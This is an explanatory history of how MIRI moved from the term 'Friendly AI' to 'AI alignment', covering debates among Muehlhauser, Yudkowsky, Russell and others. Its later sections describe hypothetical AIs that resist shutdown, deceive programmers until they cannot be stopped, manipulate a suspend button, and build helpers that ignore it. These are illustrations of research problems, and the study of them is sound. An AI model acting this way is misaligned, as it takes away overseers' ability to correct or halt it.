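# The change from "Friendly AI" to "AI alignment" at MIRI

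## What "Friendly AI" meant and why MIRI wanted another name

"AI alignment" is today's usual name for the technical work of making advanced AI systems act in ways that turn out well for people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first groups to take up this work, called it "Friendly AI" from 2001 until about 2014. MIRI is a Californian nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013. Between 2014 and 2016, MIRI and Yudkowsky replaced "Friendly AI" with "alignment", and much of the field eventually did the same. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, a wiki entry on Yudkowsky's discussion site LessWrong, dates the change to around 2015.

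Yudkowsky worried that an AI able to rewrite its own program might improve itself far past human ability in a short time and become a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human minds in practically every field. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on AI's extreme risks, quotes his "default scenario", in which the first self-modifying AI to pass human level has, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power over the world. If so, nobody could count on restraining it, and the outcome would depend on what it chose to do. The same history credits Yudkowsky with shifting the way people framed their hopes for AI towards mathematics and decision theory. This shift mattered for the name because MIRI came to need mathematicians, and "Friendly AI" did not sound like mathematics.

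### Good behaviour, by whatever means

Yudkowsky (2001) defined "Friendly AI" by its results in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which the institute published that June. The term referred to "the production of human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, and in all systems more advanced than that. He ruled out any solution that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because it might work well for a while but would then fail completely.

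Yudkowsky used "Friendly" for a set of outward behaviours that a person would roughly call friendly, rather than for the warm manner the everyday word suggests. The term did not imply any particular inner design, such as a copy of the human instincts for friendship. One of his examples is an AI that controls traffic on a planet where one party wants everyone to drive on the right and another wants everyone to drive on the left, though the underlying goal of both is fewer accidents. A perfectly Friendly AI would direct cars to whichever side produces fewer accidents.

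Yudkowsky admitted that the definition left open which behaviours count as Friendly. His stock summary included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but he intended it for fellow humans, not for a young AI. By his standard, a perfect Friendly AI would do the right thing even if one programmer had described it wrongly. A "truly perfect" one would do so even if all the programmers had, and would redesign itself if a later researcher found a better underlying philosophy. Building such an AI would require some account of what makes one philosophy better than another.

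Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, was his attempt at such an account. An AI following CEV would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought better (the extrapolation), find where those wishes agree (the coherence), and act on the result rather than on what people ask for now. Every step raises philosophical questions that somebody has to answer, such as what distinguishes thinking better from merely thinking differently, and what the AI should do about people who still disagree after the extrapolation.

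CEV kept the name "Friendly AI". In the later wiki entry *Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky describes the phrase as an old term for an advanced AI that matches "some idealized version of humane values", and gives extrapolated volition as the example. The 2001 definition concerned an AI's actions, and this one concerns the values behind them. The later entry classes a "genie" that considers only short-term objectives as neither Friendly nor UnFriendly, but a genie that planned, helped people and harmed nobody would seem to qualify as Friendly under the 2001 wording.

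### The complaint of 2012

Readers noticed the drift. In *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"*, ChrisHallquist (2012) asked people at the institute to restate their claims without the phrase, which LessWrong's members call tabooing a word. He was responding to a remark by Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, that Friendly AI "may be incoherent and impossible". The institute's website defined a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humanity, and Hallquist wrote that Muehlhauser surely could not mean that this idea was incoherent.

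Muehlhauser looked for a definition of "Friendly AI" that would make sense of the remark and found several different ones. Yudkowsky had written of an AI "created with specified motivations". The philosopher Nick Bostrom and two Oxford colleagues, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, had written of "AI systems designed to be of low risk". Muehlhauser himself, in a paper with Anna Salamon, had required a "stable, desirable utility function". A utility function is a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome, and an agent with one tries to make that number as high as it can.

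The papers also did not keep to their definitions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, discussing Oracle AI (a system that its makers confine to answering questions), argued that anyone able to design a friendly Oracle could most likely design a friendly AI outright. Hallquist pointed out that this follows if "friendly" means having a safe utility function, but not if it means low risk, since an Oracle might be low risk only because it is confined. He feared that people would switch between a broad sense of the term (an AI that is good for humanity) and a narrow one (an AI that runs on idealised human values), and so assume, without arguing for it, that the narrow design is the right way to achieve the broad result.

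Muehlhauser's reply in the comments on Hallquist's post lent some support to this. He wrote that Friendly AI would be impossible if something like CEV were the only way to get a beneficial superintelligence and nobody ever made sense of combining and extrapolating human values. This defence works only if "Friendly AI" is taken in the narrow sense. Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, collected older uses and found the same split. Yudkowsky seemed to use the phrase for safe AI in general, while some other writers took it to mean one particular design of his. In 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had called it "one particular approach" to giving machines morality. The commenter PhilGoetz thought the phrase existed to win people's agreement before they knew what it meant. fubarobfusco replied that a programmer can want a fast sorting procedure, and know something about what it should do, without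 yet knowing how to write one.

A follow-up post, *I think I've found the source of what's been bugging me about "Friendly AI"*, traced the trouble to a view Yudkowsky had set out five years earlier in an essay about wishes. He held that a powerful genie is safe only if you can tell it to do what you *should* wish for. A reader who accepts this has little reason to separate the broad sense of "Friendly AI" from the narrow one, since both apply to the same powerful AIs. Using the name with anyone else meant assuming a conclusion that still needed defending.

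### Muehlhauser's list

By 2013 MIRI had a practical reason to care how it sounded. At an October 2013 meeting, transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Muehlhauser explained why he had switched from strategy research to technical research at the start of that year. He said, among other reasons, that technical work attracted smarter people and gained more traction with academics. At the same meeting, Yudkowsky still described his next task as writing up open problems in "Friendly AI".

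People around MIRI were already trying out other names. In the LessWrong thread *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, written while Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was still in draft, Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to the site, objected to "AI control". He argued that a person could control an AI perfectly and do terrible things with it, and that the phrase made the problem sound like a branch of engineering, like aircraft flight control, when he thought its core was philosophical. Carl Shulman, then a research fellow at MIRI, accepted that "control" was ambiguous but replied that "Friendliness just sounds silly". Shulman also used "safe", but recognized that one can make an AI safe just by limiting what it can do, which leaves out the wish to benefit from it. Wei Dai had also suggested "optimal AI" to Muehlhauser, who did not like it.

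Muehlhauser was still using the old name in print in early 2014, in the title of *Why We Need Friendly AI*, which he wrote with Bostrom. In *Some alternatives to "Friendly AI"* (Muehlhauser, 2014), published that June, he asked what should replace it. He granted that the term had some advantages but worried that it might suggest MIRI was trying to build C-3PO, the anxious robot from *Star Wars*, and that it sounded "a bit whimsical for a serious research program". Most of his candidates used "AGI", short for artificial general intelligence, a system that can reason across about as wide a range of tasks as a person can.

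| Candidate | In its favour | Muehlhauser's objection |
|---|---|---|
| AGI safety, safe AGI | Easy to interpret; people like being safe, and governments like to say they fund safety | Listeners might think the goal impossible and the research a pipe dream |
| High-assurance AGI | Engineers already use "high assurance" for systems they build from the ground up to strict guarantees, such as autopilots | Nobody would believe in that much assurance for an AGI; it sounds even less attainable than "safe AGI" |
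| AGI control, superintelligence control | Brings to mind containment, which most people find more feasible | Might sound like a defence of enslaving sentient machines |
| Ethical AGI | None given | Sounds too philosophical; seems to assume that objective moral facts exist; implies that most of the work lies in choosing the AI's goals |
| Beneficial AGI | Better than "ethical AGI" | Sounds like cranks writing about niceness without any mathematics |

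Almost everything in the table is a guess about how listeners would react, and accuracy counted for less. Muehlhauser, for instance, thought containment was probably not an ultimate solution, but he did not mind if "control" suggested otherwise, since people could learn better later. The exception is his remark about choosing goals, which is a claim about the research itself. It fits poorly with a name that many readers had come to associate with CEV, a proposal about which goals to choose.

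Muehlhauser preferred "AGI safety". A friend had warned that the phrase would offend ordinary AI researchers by implying that their work was unsafe. Muehlhauser had never encountered that reaction, and he noted that researchers already spoke of "safe reinforcement learning" without upsetting anybody. But he called it his "least-disliked term" and wished for better options.

### The argument in the comments

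The most concrete objection to the old name came from a commenter whom Muehlhauser calls Toby, apparently the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. He talked with parts of the UK government about the risks of AGI and said he could never use the term "friendly AI" there without seriously undermining his own points. He wrote that the term had become an albatross and left people in the field without a usable name for their work.

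In a much longer comment, someone who was apparently Yudkowsky took the other side. Muehlhauser's reply addresses him as the person who had probably picked "Friendly AI". He thought "safe AI" misleadingly suggested that AIs are dangerous for some mysterious reason and that engineers fix this by adding a part, such as a conscience module or Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics. He believed that most possible self-improving AIs would be indifferent to human existence and would use people's atoms for other things. He thought that avoiding this required building an AI from the ground up around something very close to an idealised version of one's own utility function.

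Yudkowsky had said much the same at the October 2013 meeting, where he told his visitors that one probably could not add a Friendly architecture to an existing AI. One of them, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, was not convinced that safety had to be built in from the start. He saw a sliding scale, on which more technical work on safety would allow engineers to add it later. Using a name that implied safety had to be built in from the start would therefore have meant taking a side in an open technical dispute.

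In the long comment, the writer also worried about how MIRI's supporters would react to the word "safety". Most of them, he said, had technophilic backgrounds. They had watched campaigners use the word against nuclear power and genetically modified food, and would take it as a demand for unlimited spending on tiny risks. He could not imagine the security expert Bruce Schneier backing anything called "safe computing", because everyone in that field knows that no system is perfectly safe. "Friendly AI", he said, was meant "to just not sound like anything, more or less". He thought any more technical replacement should perhaps have the same quality, and might come from Greek or Latin roots. Failing that, he preferred "high-assurance AI" to "safe AI".

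Muehlhauser answered that these objections mostly did not apply to "AGI safety", as distinct from "safe AGI". He pointed out that Schneier works happily in a field called computer security, and nobody takes that name as a promise of perfect security. Muehlhauser conceded that "safety" might suggest patching a few threats, but he thought this a minor drawback, because the speaker could explain the rest once the listener was willing to listen. He also thought his critic had the wrong audience in mind. He argued that MIRI was held back by a shortage of brilliant researchers, and that a "whimsical home-brewed term like 'Friendly AI'" made them hard to attract. If MIRI could attract them, he thought, the money would follow.

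Muehlhauser gave no example of a researcher whom the name had driven away, and the first-hand report in the thread, from Toby, was about officials. Muehlhauser also said that academics were put off by a tone that was shockingly arrogant by their standards and by an apparent ignorance of related work, so a new name could have solved only part of the problem. But the case for keeping the old name was even weaker. If "Friendly AI" was meant to suggest nothing in particular, it failed. One commenter had found that people took it to mean an AI that is your friend or one that obeys orders, and another thought it now sounded like a companion robot. Muehlhauser expected LessWrong's readers to be fonder of the term than anyone, yet they apparently favoured an alternative in a poll under the post, though they had just read his case against it.

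Muehlhauser was unsure whether Yudkowsky or Bostrom had coined the name, writing "you (or was it Bostrom?)". The evidence points to Yudkowsky. In a 2008 book chapter, which Kaj Sotala quotes in the 2012 thread, Yudkowsky wrote that he had "proposed the term" and that he capitalised it to distinguish it from the ordinary word. Goertzel, who disagreed with him about the substance, also credited him in 2006 with introducing the term. A rival claim that circulated on LessWrong credits Bostrom with the underlying concept, but it cites no text of his and does not concern the phrase.

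Several commenters disliked "safety" for a reason closer to Shulman's than to Yudkowsky's. One wrote that the safest and most controlled AGI would do little more than automate existing labour, but he wanted a machine that would surpass humans at achieving human goals. Another thought "AGI safety" sounded like research on keeping a possibly unfriendly AGI from becoming powerful enough to be dangerous, which was only part of what MIRI had in mind. The commenters proposed a couple of dozen other names, including stable, secure, benign, humane and human-compatible AI, and "Certus-AI", from Latin. Nobody proposed "alignment", which MIRI used in its research agenda six months later.

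## Russell's "value alignment" and MIRI's research agenda of December 2014

In November 2014, a month before MIRI published its research agenda, Stuart Russell wrote about "alignment" in "Of Myths and Moonshine", a short essay for an online debate about the dangers of AI. Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading AI textbook, asked his colleagues to build AI that is "provably aligned with human values" and called this task "the value alignment problem".

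Edge.org, a website that publishes conversations among scientists and writers, began the debate with *The Myth Of AI* (2014), dated 14 November, by the computer scientist and musician Jaron Lanier. Lanier thought that recent warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were a "silly way of expressing anxiety about where technology is going". He argued that if small killer drones ever became cheap, the drones would be the problem, and it would hardly matter whether an AI or a group of teenagers sent them out. Edge invited others to respond. Muehlhauser criticised several of the responses in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), posted on MIRI's blog on 18 November, and later added a note that Russell "has now added a nice reply". Russell's essay therefore seems to have appeared on or after 18 November. LessWrong's members were sharing it before the end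 of the month.

### An objective with something missing

Russell took his title from the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as "the merest moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell told the story to show that an expert's claim that something is impossible can turn out to be wrong within hours. He accepted that this proved nothing about AI, but thought a convincing argument for a more than infinitesimal chance of disaster was enough to justify concern. He also accepted that many existing arguments were bad, such as those that extrapolated from faster computer chips or relied on machines spontaneously becoming conscious and evil.

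Russell assumed only a machine that makes very good decisions, meaning decisions with a high expected score on the utility function its designer gave it. He saw two problems with such a machine. The designer may have written a function that is not "perfectly aligned with the values of the human race", since nobody can easily say what those values are. And whatever its task, a capable enough machine will try to stay in existence and to acquire computers and other resources, because both help it to succeed. Each problem makes the other more serious. People could correct a badly chosen objective if the machine let them switch it off, and they would have less to fear from a self-protecting machine that did exactly what they wanted.

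Russell explained why a slightly wrong objective can lead to a very bad result. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. Suppose an AI has 100 units of water a day to divide among a town's farms, its homes and its river, and each unit sent to the farms adds one tonne to the harvest. The designer tells the AI to make the harvest as large as possible, so the objective depends on only one of the three variables (*n* = 3, *k* = 1). Sending all the water to the farms gives the largest harvest, 100 tonnes, so the AI leaves the homes and the river dry. If the designer then adds a rule that the homes must get at least 20 units, the AI sends 80 units to the farms, 20 to the homes and still none to the river.

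The AI in this example takes the townspeople's water without any hostility to them, because its objective gives no value to water in their homes and some value to even a tiny gain in the harvest. Russell wrote "often" rather than "always" because the effect depends on a trade-off. The homes and the river lose their water because they compete with the farms for it, but the AI would have no reason to change the colour of the pipes. Russell compared the problem to the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". He added that a highly capable decision-maker with access to the internet could do irreversible damage, in effect answering Lanier's point about drones.

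Russell wanted AI researchers to change their goal from pure intelligence to intelligence aligned with human values. He expected them to need value alignment for practical reasons anyway, even in fairly unintelligent systems that work around people. He took nuclear fusion as his example, where researchers treat containment as an ordinary part of the subject. He did not want governments to regulate basic research, and said nobody in the field was asking for that.

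Russell's slides for a talk, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, describe ways to align a machine, which the essay did not. The slides are undated but quote an article from 2014. Under the heading "Value alignment", Russell listed inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches how someone behaves and works out what goals would explain that behaviour. He also listed a cooperative version, in which the machine begins very unsure of what people want and acts cautiously until it knows more. He named some obvious difficulties, including that people are irrational and weak-willed and that values differ between cultures. Under other headings, he discussed sealing an AI off from the world and limiting it to answering questions. So Russell used "value alignment" to mean getting the right objective into the machine, and he treated confinement as a different approach.

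### How LessWrong's readers took the essay

A LessWrong member reposted the whole essay on the site and called it an extraordinarily good introduction to the subject. Several readers already knew the argument and were struck more by who was making it. One found it striking that a respected, mainstream researcher now held a view close to MIRI's and asked whether Russell had ever dealt with MIRI; another answered that he had. Others pointed out that the 2009 edition of Russell's textbook had already discussed Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky.

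A commenter picked out the phrases "AI value alignment problem" and "AI goal alignment problem" and recommended them to MIRI as "a branding suggestion". He expected companies to start using stock-trading programs that rewrite themselves, and thought they would pay for a proof that the rewritten program was still trying to make them money. He thought an institute for "the friendliness of AI" would mean little to such a company, but one that studied how to preserve an AI's goals through modification would interest it, even if the research was the same. He set aside the question of which values an AI should have, saying it was largely not technical. Muehlhauser had made much the same argument in June.

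Other readers disliked the word "provably". One argued that no such proof could exist, because "human being" has no mathematical definition and because an AI cannot be aligned with two people whose values conflict. Someone replied that, unless the conflict was drastic, an AI could still do reasonably well by both people if it pursued some combination of their values, but they did not address the missing definition. Russell may have had reservations about the word too, since when he proposed "provably beneficial AI" in his slides, he put an asterisk after each of the first two words.

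On 8 December, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge summarised the essay in *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014) and repeated Russell's phrase about provable alignment. Russell was one of the centre's external advisers, so the summary shows the phrase spreading among people who already shared his concerns rather than among AI researchers in general.

### MIRI's new agenda

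MIRI had changed its vocabulary by then, though not yet in public. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, later checked the drafts of its research agenda and reported that they still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and used "aligned AI" by 20 November. He also noticed that earlier drafts contained phrases such as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers", so MIRI's writers were using "aligned" as an ordinary word before they made it the name of their goal. In his blog post of 18 November, Muehlhauser was still writing "AGI safety", the term he had settled on in June.

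MIRI released the agenda on 23 December, in a post called *Our new technical research agenda overview*. In the agenda itself, Soares and Fallenstein's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein put the new word in the title and defined it on the second page. A smarter-than-human system is "aligned with human interests", or simply "aligned", if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". They thought that making such a system required people to meet three challenges:

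- creating an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it is given;
- specifying beneficial goals formally;
- making sure that the agent helps its programmers to improve its design, since the first version is bound to contain mistakes.

Russell's essay was mainly about the need for beneficial goals. Soares and Fallenstein gave most of their space, about six pages, to reliability, because they thought it offered the most questions that researchers could already work on. They gave only about one page to "value learning", the problem of getting an AI to learn what people value. One of their examples shows why they considered reliability a separate problem. Two researchers had used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up signals from nearby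 computers. The researchers had not thought of this solution and would not have seen it in a simplified simulation. Soares and Fallenstein expected a superintelligence to find far stranger solutions, and concluded that nobody should trust such a system on the basis of tests alone.

They also described a case in which nobody disagrees about values. Suppose someone wants to score an AI by how much diamond the world contains after it acts. Everyone agrees on what diamond is, and it has an exact definition as an arrangement of carbon atoms. But the AI may come to model the world in terms of quantum physics, without listing any atoms, and somebody then has to say which parts of the model count as diamond. Soares and Fallenstein called this the "ontology identification" problem and considered it unsolved. Learning human values better would not solve it. The other topics under reliability were even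 further from ethics. They included how an agent with limited computing power should reason about mathematical facts it has not yet proved, and how it can reason reliably about agents more intelligent than itself.

The third challenge comes from the self-protection Russell had described. An AI that expects its programmers to change its goals has a reason to deceive or resist them. Soares and Fallenstein wanted designs that remove this incentive, so that people can correct an AI after making a mistake with its values.

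The 2014 agenda nonetheless defined alignment by whether an AI pursues beneficial goals. Yudkowsky's 2001 definition of "Friendly AI" had concerned an AI's actions, however its designers brought them about. Under the agenda's definition, an AI that had harmful goals but was too well confined to act on them would not count as aligned. Bensinger has since said that MIRI always meant "alignment" to cover confinement and limits on an AI's abilities. The agenda's definition does not support him, though its list of problems is much broader than value learning.

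### What changed in the later version

Soares and Fallenstein later revised the agenda for an anthology planned for 2017. The new version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), kept the old report number and therefore its date, which makes the two easy to confuse. MIRI still has the original on its website, as Bensinger pointed out after a forum commenter wrote that it no longer seemed to exist online. MIRI also maintains a page that lists superseded versions of its papers.

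The later version keeps the December 2014 definition of "aligned" but adds a footnote. In it, Soares and Fallenstein wrote that "aligned with the interests of sentient beings" might be more careful wording, because they would not want to benefit people at the expense of sentient animals, or of sentient machines if anyone builds them. They made a matching change in the text, replacing the aim of a positive impact "on humanity" with one "on the world".

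They also removed an inconsistency. In the first version, they wrote that reliable, error-tolerant designs "are only beneficial if they are aligned with human interests". Here "aligned" means having the right goals, which a reliable machine might lack, but by their own definition an aligned system must also be reliable. In the revision, they wrote that such designs are beneficial only if the agent "actually pursues desirable outcomes". The original wording suggests that even the people who introduced the word at MIRI found it natural to use it in Russell's narrower sense.

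### Who chose the word

According to Bensinger, Russell suggested "alignment" to MIRI in 2014, before anyone was using it publicly. In a fuller account, Bensinger wrote that both Russell and MIRI wanted to replace "the Friendly AI problem" and disliked "the control problem", the name Nick Bostrom had used in *Superintelligence*. Russell proposed "the alignment problem" in conversation, MIRI liked it, and both began to use it.

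Bensinger worked at MIRI and could consult its drafts, so his dates are good evidence, but his account of the conversation is weaker. He wrote the fuller version years later, after a brief talk with Yudkowsky, and did not say who was present when Russell made the suggestion. Soares skimmed it and said that it did not quite match his own recollections, so Bensinger advised readers to treat it with caution. There is also some reason to doubt that Russell disliked Bostrom's phrase very much, since he used both "the problem of control" and "value alignment" in the same slides and returned to Bostrom's phrase in later years.

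David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as davidad, gave a different history in an answer to the LessWrong question *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*. He wrote that "AI alignment" came from Russell's November essay, and that Bensinger picked it up from there and Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015. Dalrymple was working from published texts, so he could establish when a phrase first appeared in print but not what Russell had said to MIRI beforehand.

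The dates fit Bensinger's account better. Russell's essay seems to have appeared no earlier than 18 November, and one LessWrong reader complained that it came much later than the other replies. MIRI had changed its drafts by 20 November. If MIRI took the word from the published essay, it must have rewritten its agenda within about two days. MIRI more likely got the word from a conversation, or perhaps from an early draft of the essay. Dalrymple's account also omits the December agenda, in which Soares and Fallenstein used the new word before Yudkowsky supposedly adopted it.

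Russell, however, may not think that he invented the term. A forum user who helped to host an event with him asked him about it there, and reported that Russell said he had not coined the name of the problem. Russell is the best-placed witness, but this is a second-hand report of a short exchange, without the exact question or his exact words. It is also compatible with Bensinger's account, because Russell could have recommended the term without having invented it.

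Shapiro and Shachter (2002) had already used the phrase "value alignment", in *User-agent value alignment*, for a problem much like Russell's. They began from the principal-agent problem in economics, in which one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent) whose aims are different, and has to find incentives that make the agent serve the principal's aims. In their version, the principal is a person and the agent is a machine that the person uses, which can perceive and do only a limited range of things. They showed that it is always possible to create the conditions the two need to establish trust. The paper was part of a symposium that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence lists under the title *Safe Learning Agents*.

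Dalrymple, who drew attention to this paper, thought it plausible that Russell had taken the phrase from it. But he had no evidence that Russell had read it, and he noted that few people had ever cited it. "Aligned" is an ordinary word for things that point the same way, and several people could have applied it to machines independently. MIRI seems to have taken from Russell the decision to use the word as the name of the problem.

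### Why MIRI left out "value"

Bensinger recalled that MIRI chose "alignment" or "AI alignment" over Russell's "value alignment" because it did not want people to equate value learning with the entire problem. The agenda supports his account, since Soares and Fallenstein made value learning only one of their six research topics. People who heard "value alignment" would probably have assumed that value learning was the main topic.

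He also thought the longer phrase was confusing. It can suggest that people and AIs each have values and that the task is to align the two sets. In everyday speech, "values" belong to people, and "goals" or "preferences" would be more neutral words for a machine. Yudkowsky had also long used "values" to mean what humanity truly wants. Bensinger presented this as his own opinion and did not say that anyone at MIRI had raised it in 2014.

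In 2024 Bensinger gave a similar reason for dropping "Friendly AI". He wrote that MIRI had wanted a more neutral term, because "Friendliness" made the work sound as if it were purely about putting the right values into a machine, and that a "more generic and low-content word seemed desirable". Muehlhauser's stated complaint in June 2014 was instead that the old name sounded whimsical and put researchers off. But Bensinger's recollection does fit the long comment from that month's debate. The commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, wanted a word with little content, though he believed "Friendly AI" already was one.

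MIRI did not always leave out "value". In July 2016, MIRI said it had retitled the agenda to distinguish it from a second one, on machine learning, which it planned to call "Value Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems".

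## How Yudkowsky explained the new word, 2015 to 2017

Soares and Fallenstein defined "aligned" in December 2014 but did not explain why MIRI had chosen the word. Yudkowsky gave his reasons on Arbital, an online encyclopedia. He created the page *AI alignment* on 26 March 2015 and last updated it on 27 January 2017. It describes the subject as the problem of developing advanced machine intelligences such that "running them produces good outcomes in the real world" (Yudkowsky, 2015). He treated "good" as a placeholder for something people were still debating. He also wanted "AI alignment theory" to cover the whole field around the problem, including the dispute over how quickly an AI's abilities might grow.

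### An older name on the same page

LessWrong's revision history of the page is undated and out of order, but comparing the wordings gives a rough sequence. In the earliest version, Yudkowsky called the subject "value alignment theory" or "AI alignment theory", and mentioned "Friendly AI theory" as another name for it. He later made "AI alignment" the main name, alongside the longer "alignment problem for advanced agents". He then used "value alignment problem" more narrowly, as Russell's name for the "primary subproblem" of matching an AI's preferences to human ones. He seems to have added his explanation of the word "alignment" and his objections to other names later still, because one version has the new name without them.

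Yudkowsky therefore wrote down his reasons before the end of January 2017, after MIRI had been using the word for months and perhaps for two years. The reasons show how he defended the choice, but they are weaker evidence of why MIRI made it in 2014. The broad definition is older than the reasons. In its earliest wording, the subject was already how to develop an AI such that running it "produces good real-world outcomes".

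The early name also complicates Bensinger's recollection that MIRI left out "value" in 2014 so that people would not equate value learning with the entire problem. Yudkowsky still called the entire problem "value alignment theory" in 2015 or later, and several subpages of Arbital's *AI alignment* kept that name, including a glossary and a list of researchers. On Arbital, "value" in "value alignment" meant whatever goals the speaker had for the future of intelligent life, so the phrase was about as broad as "alignment" alone. Readers who had not seen the glossary were unlikely to guess this, which may be why he dropped the phrase.

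### Rockets and bridges

Yudkowsky wanted "alignment" to convey pointing an AI in a direction, as engineers have to point a rocket once they have built it. An engineer can work on a rocket's steering without an opinion on whether it should go to the Moon or Mars. The comparison separates two questions that people had treated as one under "Friendly AI": whether builders can direct an AI as they intend, and what they should direct it to do.

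The image is narrower than the definition, however. Yudkowsky counted estimating how fast AIs will improve as part of alignment theory, although that work doesn't involve pointing an AI anywhere. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who took up the word in 2017, noticed the mismatch. He thought the page strongly suggested that alignment was about pointing an AI in a direction, but added that Yudkowsky might merely have given the field a suggestive name and then defined it as whatever was important.

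Yudkowsky objected that "control problem", Bostrom's phrase, can sound adversarial, as if the rocket were already heading the wrong way and somebody had to wrestle with it. Muehlhauser and Wei Dai had already objected to "control" for other reasons. Yudkowsky's objection reflects a view about design that he explained in a talk at Stanford in May 2016. MIRI posted an abridged transcript, *AI Alignment* (2016), on 28 December. According to the transcript, he said that an AI in normal operation should not be searching for ways to defeat its safeguards, even if its makers expect the search to find nothing. On this view, people who have to wrestle with their AI have already made a mistake. But people do make mistakes, and Yudkowsky spent much of the same talk on AIs that resist or deceive their programmers. Anyone who expects the first advanced AIs to be badly aimed could reasonably want a term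 for the problem of controlling them.

Yudkowsky objected that "AI safety" understates how far alignment ought to be part of building the machine. He pointed out that there is no separate theory of "bridge safety" for building bridges that do not fall down. He had apparently raised the same objection to "safe AI" in the June 2014 debate.

Yudkowsky argued for it in the Stanford talk with a fable. Programmers build an AI to produce smiles, and at first it does this by making the people around it happy. After an upgrade it thinks of giving people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for administering drugs. After another upgrade it thinks of altering people's brains to produce their own opiates, which the penalty does not cover. By now it understands that the programmers would edit its goals if they knew, so it behaves reassuringly until they can no longer stop it. Each patch rules out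 one plan, and the AI then finds the most similar plan that is still available. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI with a bad utility function and "five patches" will appear to work and then fail when it gets smarter.

The fable is a good argument against patching a bad goal, but it does not show that everything added late must fail, a claim Jacob Steinhardt had doubted in 2013. Muehlhauser's example of computer security, a separate field that does useful work, also counts against the comparison with bridges. Bridge designers work out safety margins as they design the bridge, so the bridge example supports Yudkowsky. The word "alignment" does little to convey his point. A mechanic aligns the wheels of a finished car, and Yudkowsky's own rocket gets its direction after it is built. Both examples suggest building something first and directing it later, which is the picture he was arguing against.

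He made no such objection to "Friendly AI", which he listed without comment among the other names for the problem. He explained why he preferred "alignment" to "control" and "safety", but not why he gave up "Friendly AI", a name he had coined himself.

### A robot and a cauldron

Yudkowsky gave the Stanford talk on 5 May 2016, in a lecture series run by the university's Symbolic Systems programme, and called it "The AI Alignment Problem: Why It's Hard, and Where to Start". Its four parts covered why advanced AIs will act as if they have utility functions, some unsolved problems, reasons to expect difficulty, and current work. His slides (Yudkowsky 2016, *AI Alignment*) follow the title with a sentence from Russell's November 2014 essay, in which Russell says that the main worry is the ability to make high-quality decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness". Later in the talk, Yudkowsky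 used the essay's sentence about *n* variables to explain why an AI that maximises smiles might fill galaxies with tiny molecular smiley faces.

The first part is about consistent preferences. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San José to San Francisco and Berkeley to San José will keep paying for rides in a circle. Yudkowsky argued that an agent advanced enough to avoid such losses will behave as if it has a utility function, and that Asimov's laws of robotics are no help because they are not a utility function.

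His main example comes from the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and cannot make it stop. A robot with the same job scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, so its expected score is the probability that the cauldron is full. The person who wants the water also scores a full cauldron at 1, but scores a flooded workshop at −10, a death at −1,000, and many other outcomes as well. Suppose the robot is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full. Adding one more bucket would raise this to 99.99%, with a 1% chance of flooding the workshop.

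| Action | Chance the cauldron is full | Chance of a flood | Robot's expected score | Person's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 99.9% | 0% | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Pour another bucket | 99.99% | 1% | 0.9999 | 0.8999 |

The robot gains 0.0009 by pouring, and the person loses about a hundred times as much. If the designer adds a penalty for floods, the robot will leave this bucket alone, but it will still have no reason to stop, because its certainty never reaches 100%. It can always gain a little from some further action that nobody thought to penalise. In Yudkowsky's telling, it builds more robots to keep the cauldron full in case something happens to the first one. It does this because extra robots make a full cauldron slightly more likely, not because it has any drive to survive or reproduce.

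An off switch, which Yudkowsky called a suspend button, is harder to add than it sounds. The designer might give the robot a score of 1 for a full cauldron while the button is unpressed, and a score of 1 for shutting down after someone presses it. If shutting down is easier than filling the cauldron, the robot has a reason to trick people into pressing the button, and if shutting down is harder, it has a reason to stop them from pressing it.

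One proposal is to add a correction that makes filling the cauldron and shutting down equally attractive to the robot. If the robot expects 0.999 from filling the cauldron and 0.9999 from shutting down, the correction subtracts 0.0009 from the second figure. Researchers hoped that the robot would then leave the button alone and keep it working, but they found that it acts as if nobody will ever press the button. The robot therefore has no reason to keep the button connected, and it may build helpers that ignore the button. Yudkowsky described the problem as open.

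### One strawberry

In the abstract for his talk *The AI Alignment Problem*, Yudkowsky (2016) proposed an even simpler task. He supposed that you could specify exactly the preferences of an agent as intelligent and powerful as you like, and asked, "could you get it to safely move one strawberry onto a plate?" Doing this safely is difficult because the agent has the same reason as the robot to take endless precautions. The obvious remedy is to make it prefer plans that change little else in the world, but nobody knew how to write that preference down.

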